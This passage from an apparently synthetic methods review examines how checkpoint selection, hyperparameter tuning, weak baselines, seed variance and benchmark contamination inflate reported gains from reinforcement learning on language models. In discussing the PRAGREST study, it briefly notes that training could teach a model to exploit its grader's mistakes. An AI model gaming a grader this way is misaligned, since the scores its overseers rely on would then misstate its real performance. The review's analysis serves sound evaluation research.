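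With so few checkpoints and such clear improvement, luck had little chance to affect the choice. The same rule would be riskier in a run with dozens of checkpoints whose scores barely differ. The authors also compared different settings of their method on these six benchmarks, so the fact that the final checkpoint scored best doesn't rule out other kinds of test-set reuse.

### Selecting on separate problems

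Liu and colleagues scored each reinforcement learning method every 10 steps for 200 steps, using problems held out from the training data, and kept the best checkpoint. They applied the same rule to their own method and the baselines. They report that every method levelled off after roughly 100 to 120 steps.

The last eight to ten checkpoints of each run were therefore close in quality, and chance probably decided which had the highest validation score. That does little harm to the published result, because luck on the validation problems doesn't carry over to AIME. As far as the choice of checkpoint is concerned, the chosen checkpoint's AIME score is as likely to be too low as too high.

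Validation scores can still predict test scores poorly. The training data in this study consists of mathematics and science questions, while the tests also include programming and puzzles, so the checkpoint with the best validation score may not score best on programming.

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had to make their own validation problems. They train models to understand implied meanings, such as the indirect request in "I want to wear that blue shirt, but it is very creased." The model generates its own training questions. For validation, they ran the generator again, drew 100 questions from each of six categories and discarded any that appeared in the training data.

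They saved a checkpoint at every training step and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the validation set, taking the later step in a tie. No validation question appears in any of the four test benchmarks.

The weak point of this procedure is the grader, an untrained copy of the model that marks answers for both the training reward and validation. In a check on 100 answers, it agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time. If training teaches the model to exploit the grader's mistakes, the validation score will rise too, and the team may select a worse model. The test scores would reveal the poor choice, because the grader isn't used to compute them.

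In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) could generate validation problems whose answers a program can check. The problems concern arguments whose conclusions may fail when new information arrives. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and compared its checkpoints on 96 development problems. The last checkpoint was the best, as in *DyJR*.

With 96 problems and an accuracy near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 5 points. That is too imprecise for a published result but may be precise enough for choosing a checkpoint. A noisy validation set can lead a team to select a somewhat worse model, but it doesn't bias the test score.

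Deveci and colleagues also noticed a less obvious leak. They had used the starting model's scores on their public benchmark of 1,440 problems to help decide which kinds of problem to train on. Their main test therefore used another 1,440 problems that had played no part in these decisions. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 53.3% on the unused problems and from 20.8% to 52.7% on the public benchmark. The leak made no visible difference here, but they needed the second set to find that out.

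### Does validation pick good checkpoints?

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that rules for choosing a checkpoint without the test set can select worse models, which makes those rules less attractive. The researchers trained three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer on three collections of problems, with three random seeds each, and every run produced 10 checkpoints. They compared five selection rules on four benchmarks, so each training collection gave 12 comparisons (three models times four benchmarks).

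When the training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition mathematics, the best validation reward won none of the 12 comparisons and the last checkpoint won two. The authors' own method won nine. It works as follows:

1. During training, record the reward for each of the model's eight answers to a question, along with the probability the model gave to each token. Training already computes both.
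2. For each checkpoint, collect the questions from the 100 steps before it.
3. Measure the model's uncertainty about each answer as u = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_t, where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. Average u over the eight answers.
4. Keep only the most uncertain questions. When training on GSM8K, the authors kept between 3% and 10%, depending on the model.
5. Average the rewards on those questions, and select the checkpoint with the highest average.

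The idea is that hard questions reveal differences between checkpoints, while nearly all checkpoints can solve the easy ones. The method needs no validation set or extra answers from the model.

However, its scores are based on few questions. Each step used eight questions, so a 100-step window contains 800, and 3% of those is 24. If rewards are either 0 or 1, chance differences in which questions appear can give a 24-question average a standard deviation of up to 10 points. Each checkpoint is also scored on different questions, so one can score highest because its hard questions were slightly easier.

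Validation's poor result is less pronounced across the whole study. When the models trained on GSM8K, the validation rule won four comparisons and the last checkpoint won two. Averaged over all 36 combinations of model, training collection and benchmark, accuracy was 18.5% for validation, 18.7% for the last checkpoint and 19.9% for the new method. Counting wins exaggerates small differences, and the 12 comparisons for DeepScaleR come from only nine training runs. The study provides no strong evidence that validation selects worse models than taking the last checkpoint, and no evidence that it selects better ones.

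The new method beats the last checkpoint by an average of 1.2 points, mostly because of two benchmarks. The table shows its lead averaged across the three models and three training collections.

| Benchmark | Lead over last checkpoint (points) | Lead over best validation reward (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

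AMC 2023 is the smallest of the four. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having 50 problems, but the steps between their scores imply 40, with one graded answer to each. Even averaged over all 27 runs, the difference between two rules could have a standard error of up to about 1.5 points from randomness in the answers, so a lead of 2.8 points is suggestive but could be luck. For example, the Falcon3-1B model trained on DeepScaleR scored 10% with the new method and 5% with the last checkpoint, or 12 correct answers out of 120 against 6.

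The lead on MATH-500 is too large for that kind of noise to explain easily, because the benchmark has 500 problems. But the authors tuned the method on MATH-500, so they used a test set for validation even though the method is meant to avoid the need for a validation set. For each combination of model and training collection, they tried keeping from 1% to 20% of the questions and chose the share that gave the highest MATH-500 accuracy. Validation reward and the last checkpoint had no such advantage.

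The authors say that untuned values of 3% for weaker models and 10% for stronger ones perform almost as well. A fair test would fix those values in advance and use new problems. On Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which are larger than AMC 2023 and were not used to choose the share, the average lead over the last checkpoint was only 0.2 points.

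## How do hyperparameter search and weak baselines distort comparisons of methods?

Nguyen and colleagues tuned their checkpoint rule on MATH-500, while the rules they compared it with had nothing to tune. A similar imbalance arises whenever a team runs the baseline once but tries many settings for its own method. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, the batch size and the number of answers per problem. Each extra combination gives the team's method another chance of a lucky score.

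Suppose two methods are equally good, and every run's score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A team tries 20 settings of its new method, none better than the others, and runs the baseline once. The best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 4.7 points, too high on average, while the baseline's error averages zero. The new method will score higher than the baseline 95% of the time, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them use the new method.

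| Runs of the new method | Runs of the baseline | Average lead from luck (points) | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.7 | 95% |
| 20 | 4 | 2.1 | 83% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

With 20 runs each, both best scores are still too high, but by the same amount on average, so the comparison is fair.

Real settings usually differ in quality. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, half of the best setting's 6.6-point lead over the average one is real and half is luck. Scoring both models on new problems would remove the half due to luck. The other 3.3 points would remain, but the team would be wrong to credit them to its method, because the baseline might have gained just as much from a search over 20 settings.

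### Comparisons that tune the baseline

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) compares uniform sampling of training problems with a new method that favours problems on which the model currently gets mixed results. The new method changes the size of the updates, so the two methods may need different learning rates. Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B with both methods and tuned the learning rate separately for each in ten batch configurations, which divided each step between problems and answers in different ways. With two seeds per setting, this took 168 training runs.

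The untrained model scored 37.5%. The best result was 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with the new method. The two methods worked best with different learning rates and opposite kinds of batch, so fixing either choice in advance could have favoured one of them. Koyluoglu knew of no earlier comparison of such methods that tuned the learning rate for each configuration. If the best settings were also chosen using scores on the held-out problems, both top scores are somewhat inflated, but much of the inflation should cancel in the 1.3-point difference.

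Tuning only the baseline takes less compute than tuning both methods. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) does this when it compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many answers and trains on the correct ones. For the baseline, it tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three problem sets, 27 runs in all, and selected among them by validation accuracy. For GRPO, it used a single recipe adapted from an earlier paper, without further search. A badly tuned baseline therefore can't explain a GRPO win, but GRPO's own lack of tuning might explain a loss. The borrowed recipe still benefits from any tuning done for the earlier paper.

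### Baselines that score too low

A baseline can also score too low because the team measured it badly. Many RLVR papers compare the trained model with the same model before training. The untrained model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form that the grader can't parse, or reach the token limit before it finishes. Reinforcement learning soon teaches it to avoid these failures, so its score rises even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

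Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, examined seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with official figures from Qwen's developers or with standardized measurements. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was far too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly, so better prompts and decoding settings could have produced the whole gain without training.

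One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the reward had nothing to do with the right answer. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The right-hand column below shows the reported gains minus this 15-point difference.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over a 64.3% start (points) |
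|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The subtraction uses scores from two evaluation setups. The setup that gives the untrained model 15 more points might also raise the trained model's score, so the corrected gains are closer to a lower bound than an estimate. The higher starting score looks sound, since *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero* report 63.6% and 64.8% for the same model on MATH-500. (Qwen's report gives 55.4%, but for the full MATH test set.) Scoring the model before and after training in one setup would remove the uncertainty. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained weights and the model's individual answers so that others can do this.

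Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained from it with reinforcement learning in the same setup. The three trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the starting model. So a correct baseline reduces the measured gain from reinforcement learning on this model but doesn't eliminate it. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher than all three, at 82.9%.

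The trained model's score can be wrong too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rescored published models with one grader, one family of prompts and matched decoding budgets, averaging scores over 32 answers per problem. The table shows their results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Rescored (%) |
|---|---|---|
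| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Six of the seven scores fell, and the average change was a drop of 5.2 points. On other benchmarks, five of the seven results rose, by as much as 6.4 points. Tu and colleagues caution that the original papers used different metrics and decoding settings, so the gaps reflect how sensitive the scores are to the evaluation, not only inflation. The rescoring also can't detect luck in the choice of problems, because it used the same 30.

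Open-RS3 has the largest gap, and the correction removes nearly all of its apparent improvement. When Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated it alongside its starting model, Open-RS3 scored 29.7% and the starting model scored 28.7%.

Tu and colleagues also object to comparisons that give the trained model more attempts than the base model. A base model that solves each problem on 30% of attempts has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@5 of 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A paper that reports pass@5 for its trained model and pass@1 for the base model could show a gain of 53 points even if training had no effect. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, under the same decoding settings.

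### A short training run as the baseline

Even with a fair prompt and a good grader, a base model may do badly because it has had little practice at the task. Wang and Heckel, whose experiments nearly closed the 27-point gap between base and specialised models, gave every model the same two-stage preparation:

1. Train it with reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, so that it learns the expected format.
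2. Train it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer most of its own attempts agree on.

The second stage could cause overfitting. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half, prepared models on one half and scored them on both. The scores were nearly the same. Wang and Heckel also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning as the preparation, but one model's MATH-500 accuracy then varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the 1,000 training examples. Using this method would have made the choice of preparation data another hyperparameter.

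Not every lead disappeared. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, stayed ahead.

The experiment shows that a generic procedure with one labelled example achieves most of what the specialised methods achieve on these tests. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning does nothing, because the prepared base model has also been through it. The prepared model is a more demanding baseline than the untrained one. A new reward design that can't beat a short, generic run has little to recommend it, even if it scores far above the untrained model.

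### Decoding and prompt settings

Like temperature, top_p can change a score without changing the model. This setting restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying it moved scores by up to 8 points. They recommend keeping both settings fixed across tasks once a team has tuned them for a model. A team that picks a new temperature for every benchmark gets a new chance of a lucky score on each one.

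The advice should also specify which problems to tune on. Suppose a team tries eleven temperatures on AIME 2024, all equally good. With one run per temperature and the 4.8-point noise of R1-Distill-1.5B, the best score will be about 7.6 points too high. With ten runs per temperature, it will still be 2.4 points too high. A baseline left at its default temperature doesn't have its score inflated this way.

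It is safer to tune on separate validation problems, using the same list of temperatures and the same number of answers for every model, and to fix the settings before anyone looks at the test. The validation problems should be about as hard as the test problems and need solutions of similar length, because the best temperature for short, easy problems may be a poor choice for AIME.

A single decoding choice can even reverse a comparison, so a paper could truthfully report either model as the better one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that beat its baseline by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable token. The trained model lost by 23.6 points with "thinking mode" on, which made both models reason at length before answering.

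Papers often leave out other choices that seem too minor to mention. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed these choices one at a time on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, using 64 answers per problem to keep decoding noise small.

| Change | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| None (an identical rerun) | 0 to 1.4 |
| Moving the instruction from after the question to before it | under 2 |
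| Running the model on two processors instead of one | under 2 |
| Using another version of the AIME files, with diagrams described differently | up to 3.9 |
| Changing the order of the options, or the position of the right one, in GPQA Diamond | mostly above 5 |

Some public evaluation programs always list the correct option first in GPQA Diamond, and the models scored best with that order. A team that used such a program for its own model, then copied a rival's score from a paper that shuffled the options, could gain five points by accident. If the team instead scores both models itself in the same setup, much of this error should cancel. Publishing the instruction, file version and option order then matters mainly for people who want to reproduce the result or copy the score.

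### How many training runs does a comparison need?

If a team trains the same model twice with identical settings but different random seeds, the two resulting models will differ in quality. This training-seed variance is harder to deal with than decoding noise, because a lucky run produces a model that is actually better. That model will still score higher with more sampled answers and on new test problems. Only repeating the training with different seeds can show whether the method usually produces a model that good.

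Chance differences between runs distorted comparisons in reinforcement learning long before researchers applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, with identical settings, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that conclusions about Atari-playing programs could change once the analysis accounted for the uncertainty from using few runs.

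A standard power calculation gives the number of runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² runs per method.

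Verma measured a σ of about 5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs of each method. The table also shows smaller values of σ.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The smallest entries in the table are too low, because one or two runs are not enough to estimate σ. The table mainly shows that the figure of 99 applies to a noisy setup. Verma trained on one or a few processors, and a team with steadier training needs far fewer runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between seeds, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7.

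Estimating σ requires complete training runs. Variation between neighbouring checkpoints, or between repeated scorings of one model, is usually easier to measure but can't replace variation between runs. Scoring one trained model 64 times gives a precise estimate of that model's score, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were trained with another seed.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) audited 42 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a solution earned the reward. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated training runs, compared with 9 of the other 27, most of which were about agents that act over many steps. Of all 42 papers, 21 gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget between the new method and the baseline.

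The 42 papers are not a random sample, even of work on credit assignment, so these fractions may not hold for RLVR in general. Zhang also found that 39 of the 42 included an ablation, an experiment that removes the new component to see whether the score falls. Researchers in this area are evidently willing to do extra training runs, but they use them to test more variants. Without repeats, an ablation compares one seed with another. If σ is 5 points, removing a useless component will lower the score by more than 3 points about a third of the time.

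### When a search makes the model worse

Besides inflating scores or giving one method an unfair advantage, tuning can leave a team with a worse model than it had earlier in the search. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the final leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader in the search. To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this difference by the largest improvement any leader made over the first setting.

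For example, suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 16%, and the final leader has 17%. The search gained four points and then lost one, so relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final leader has a higher test error than the first setting.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of earlier tuning studies, excluding the roughly 38.5% of searches in which tuning had barely improved the test result. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. The rate of overtuning varied widely between studies, from almost zero in one collection to more than half of the searches in two others.

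These records come from conventional supervised learning, much of it on tabular data, so the percentages may not carry over to RLVR. They do show that a search can often pick the best setting it has found even when the validation score is several points too high. The choice becomes unreliable when the validation set is too noisy to rank the settings, as a 30-problem exam scored on one answer per problem would be.

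### Selection across a whole field

A team that tunes both methods equally and tests one idea on one benchmark can still contribute to a biased literature. Journals and readers want improvements, so ideas that don't produce them tend to go unpublished. Verma writes that the field's published record is "by construction, the small fraction of runs that worked".

Suppose 100 teams each test a different change to GRPO, and none of the changes has any effect. Each team trains one model with its change and one without, and publishes if the change wins by at least 3 points. If the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. About 14 teams will therefore publish, and they will report an average gain of about 4.5 points. This happens even though no team searched through settings or picked a checkpoint, and a reader who checked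 any one of the papers would find nothing wrong with it.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 changes really add 3 points. Half of those will pass the bar, along with about 12 of the 80 useless ones. More than half of the 22 published methods do nothing, and the reported gains of the useful ones average 5.3 points instead of 3.

Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored nine models that teams had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning and found robust, significant improvements across benchmarks in only one, DeepScaleR. Two of the nine were meant to give shorter answers, not more accurate ones, and small real gains could have gone undetected on such small exams. The results also don't show how often each training method would succeed, because nobody repeated the training.

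Published scores then become the baselines for later papers. If a team copies a score that was inflated by luck, a good new method may fail to beat it. If the team instead reruns the old method with poor settings, the new method beats it too easily. Rerunning the old method with several seeds and tuning it as carefully as the new one avoids both errors, but takes roughly twice as much compute as tuning the new method alone.

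## Do the reported gains hold on newer problems?

If part of a model's gain on AIME 2024 came from choices that happened to suit those 30 problems, the gain should shrink on another exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which was only weeks old when several of these models came out. They ran every model ten times on each exam using the same setup, which avoids underreported baselines.

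Each gain in the table is the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning minus the score of its starting model. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between the two gains, counting only decoding noise.

| Trained model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
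| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | +10.7 | +4.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The trained models' single-run scores had standard deviations of about 2 to 7 points, so most ten-run averages have a standard error of 1 or 2 points. Decoding noise therefore can't explain why the gains of LIMR, Oat-Zero-7B and SimpleRL-Zoo shrank, though it could easily explain the small change for FastCuRL. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2025 is clearly above zero, but the comparison is too noisy to rule out that the gain shrank by several points.

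The study covers 15 models trained with reinforcement learning to raise accuracy. They gained an average of 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.8 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this a "troubling overfitting trend" and conclude that supervised fine-tuning on the solutions of stronger models generalizes better. OpenThinker, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, gained 18.2 points over Qwen's instruction-tuned model on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025.

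Supervised models can have the same problem, though. OpenThinker2 beats OpenThinker by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 and 15.0 on AIME 2025, but scores 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers chose training data to suit the benchmarks they reported.

### Other reasons for a smaller gain

The standard errors in the table leave out the error that comes from having only a sample of problems on each exam. Suppose training takes a model from never solving to always solving one problem in ten, and changes nothing else. The average gain is 10 points, but gains on individual problems have a standard deviation of 30 points. With two exams of 30 problems each, the difference between the average gains on the two exams has a standard error of about 8 points, including decoding noise. LIMR's difference of 10.9 points is then only 1.4 standard errors. If training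 helps more evenly, so that the standard deviation between problems is 20 points, LIMR's difference is 1.9 standard errors.

LIMR also has the largest difference of the 15 models, so the winner's curse applies to it. The other models add less evidence than 14 independent results would, because they were all tested on the same two exams. If AIME 2024 happened to contain several problems that this kind of training helps models solve, most of the models would have benefited.

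AIME 2025 was also harder for these models. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 exam and 8.7% on the 2025 exam. Comparing gains instead of raw scores removes some of this effect, but a modest improvement may be less visible when a model solves few problems.

A rough way to allow for this is to assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both exams. LIMR raised the odds on AIME 2024 by a factor of 1.70. The same factor would take Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 8.7% to 13.9% on AIME 2025, a gain of 5.2 points. This adjustment accounts for nearly half of LIMR's missing gain. The same calculation predicts gains of 3.7 points for Oat-Zero-7B, 6.6 for FastCuRL and 7.2 for DeepScaleR, which actually gained 8.0.

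A low starting score doesn't always prevent a large gain, since Open Reasoner Zero went from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. But the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math were also limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, while the others could write 32,768. Harder problems often need longer solutions, so this limit may have hurt their results more on AIME 2025.

Choosing a lucky checkpoint probably explains only part of the difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the finished models, so the only luck left in the scores is that the chosen checkpoint happened to suit these particular problems. In the earlier example with 20 equally good checkpoints, that luck added 1.5 to 4.5 points. A team that also tuned its training data and reward on AIME 2024 could have added more, but nobody can calculate how much without a record of those choices.

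Human results offer another way to adjust for difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) matched the scores of human contestants at the same rank in 2024 and 2025. For example, if reaching the top 10% took a higher score in 2024 than in 2025, a model of similar strength should also have scored higher in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points above this prediction on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points above it. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known.

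Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the high AIME 2024 scores. If models simply found different problems hard than people do, HMMT should have shown a similar discrepancy. But the comparison can't separate contamination from selection, because developers are more likely both to train on a popular exam and to tune on it. Balunovic and colleagues count both as contamination.

### Had the base models seen the old problems?

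There is direct evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model for both LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B, had seen many of the older test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (% completed exactly) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
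| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its training data probably included these problems.

Contamination raises the starting model's score as well as the trained model's, so it inflates the gain only if training makes the model better at using what it remembers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes a way this could happen even when rewards are random. GRPO's clipping rule typically stops updates from moving a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20% from its old value. If the old probability is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so random updates raise the probability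 on average. For a token at 0.5, the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 both apply, and the updates roughly cancel. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model was already confident about, including memorized answers.

To test this, the researchers needed problems that the model could not have seen. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps and trained models on 700 problems of a given length, keeping another 300 for validation. Exact answers were too rare to learn from, so they rewarded an answer a for its closeness to the correct value b:

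r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. On MATH-500, by contrast, random rewards had raised the same model's accuracy noticeably.

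The researchers conclude that contamination explains the effect of random rewards. Their control, which uses new arithmetic problems, is useful, but these problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they require different skills and their reward gives partial credit.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Mirage or Method?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They argue that the gains depend on whether the model is already good at the task, which they measure by pass@k. Their best evidence comes from a set of puzzles that define new mathematical operations. When given truncated versions of the puzzles, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of them exactly, so contamination is unlikely, yet poor rewards still helped.

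| What the training rewarded | Qwen2.5-7B, new operations (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, new operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 27.2 | 1.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers | 82.4 | 42.6 | 76.0 |
| Random answers | 53.6 | 10.2 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 60.8 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| The right format | 37.2 | 1.5 | 68.8 |

Some of these gains may come from a low baseline. The study reports a score of 40.8% on MATH-500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Training on random rewards raised the study's score only to 57.5%, less than a better prompt would have achieved. The untrained score of 27.2% on the new operations could be too low for the same reason.

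In both studies, correct rewards worked best and helped on tasks the models had not seen, so some of the gains from reinforcement learning are real. But contamination makes a gain on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 weak evidence for a particular method, because almost any training can produce such a gain in a Qwen model.

Contamination could plausibly explain why LIMR gained more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, since its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. But a contaminated base model doesn't always lead to uneven gains. Open Reasoner Zero gained almost equally on both exams, even though its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete 4 of the 2024 problems.

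### Training on the test problems themselves

Overfitting could also mean that reinforcement learning memorizes the problems it trains on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this by deliberately training one model on a benchmark's test set and another on its training set. They scored both on the test set and defined the Oracle Performance Gap as

OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / (score after training on the test set).

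The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO show almost no advantage from training on the test.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Trained on the training set (%) | Trained on the test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the MATH test set scored 64.2%, while the one trained on worked solutions from the training set scored 42.0%, which is 34.6% lower in relative terms. Both scored below the untrained model. The supervised results on HeadQA are less reliable because, for both model sizes, the scores after training on the test set match the untrained scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

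Reinforcement learning probably causes little memorization because it gives the model little information about each problem. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of an answer or a full solution. In GRPO, the model writes its own solutions and learns only which ones were right. Chen and colleagues used five attempts per problem and five passes through the data, so the model received at most 25 right-or-wrong scores for each problem. When all five attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them, even though the answer is in the training file.

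Other results in the study fit this explanation. Training on only a tenth of the MATH training set gave a score of 73.64%, almost as high as training on all of it, so most of the gain came from something other than the particular problems. Models trained on the test probably did memorize a little, since they scored higher in all 12 further comparisons, with another algorithm, another model family and three non-mathematical tests, but always by less than a point.

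Memorization may be stronger on hard problems. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on the hardest of five difficulty levels, its accuracy on those problems rose from 52% to 64%. A model trained on the same level gained only 2.5 points on test problems of that difficulty. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 3 points on the training problems and 25 on the test problems. Each test level has only about 40 problems, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

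Chen and colleagues see a small gap between training and test performance, normally a good sign, as a fault in the benchmarks. They argue that if a model gains nothing from seeing the test problems, those problems must closely resemble the training set, and a high score on them is weak evidence of how the model will do on harder or unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, they trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on increasingly different ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 7.25 points on the most similar group to −2.5 on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, but the gain declined steadily across the groups.

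They also rewrote problems to include a false rule, such as a new order of arithmetic operations, and asked models to follow it. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

The Oracle Performance Gap doesn't measure selection bias. Even if a model has memorized nothing from the test, part of its score can come from a lucky choice of checkpoint. Selection changes only which model the team reports. A gap near zero can occur with any amount of selection bias, particularly if both models are treated the same way.

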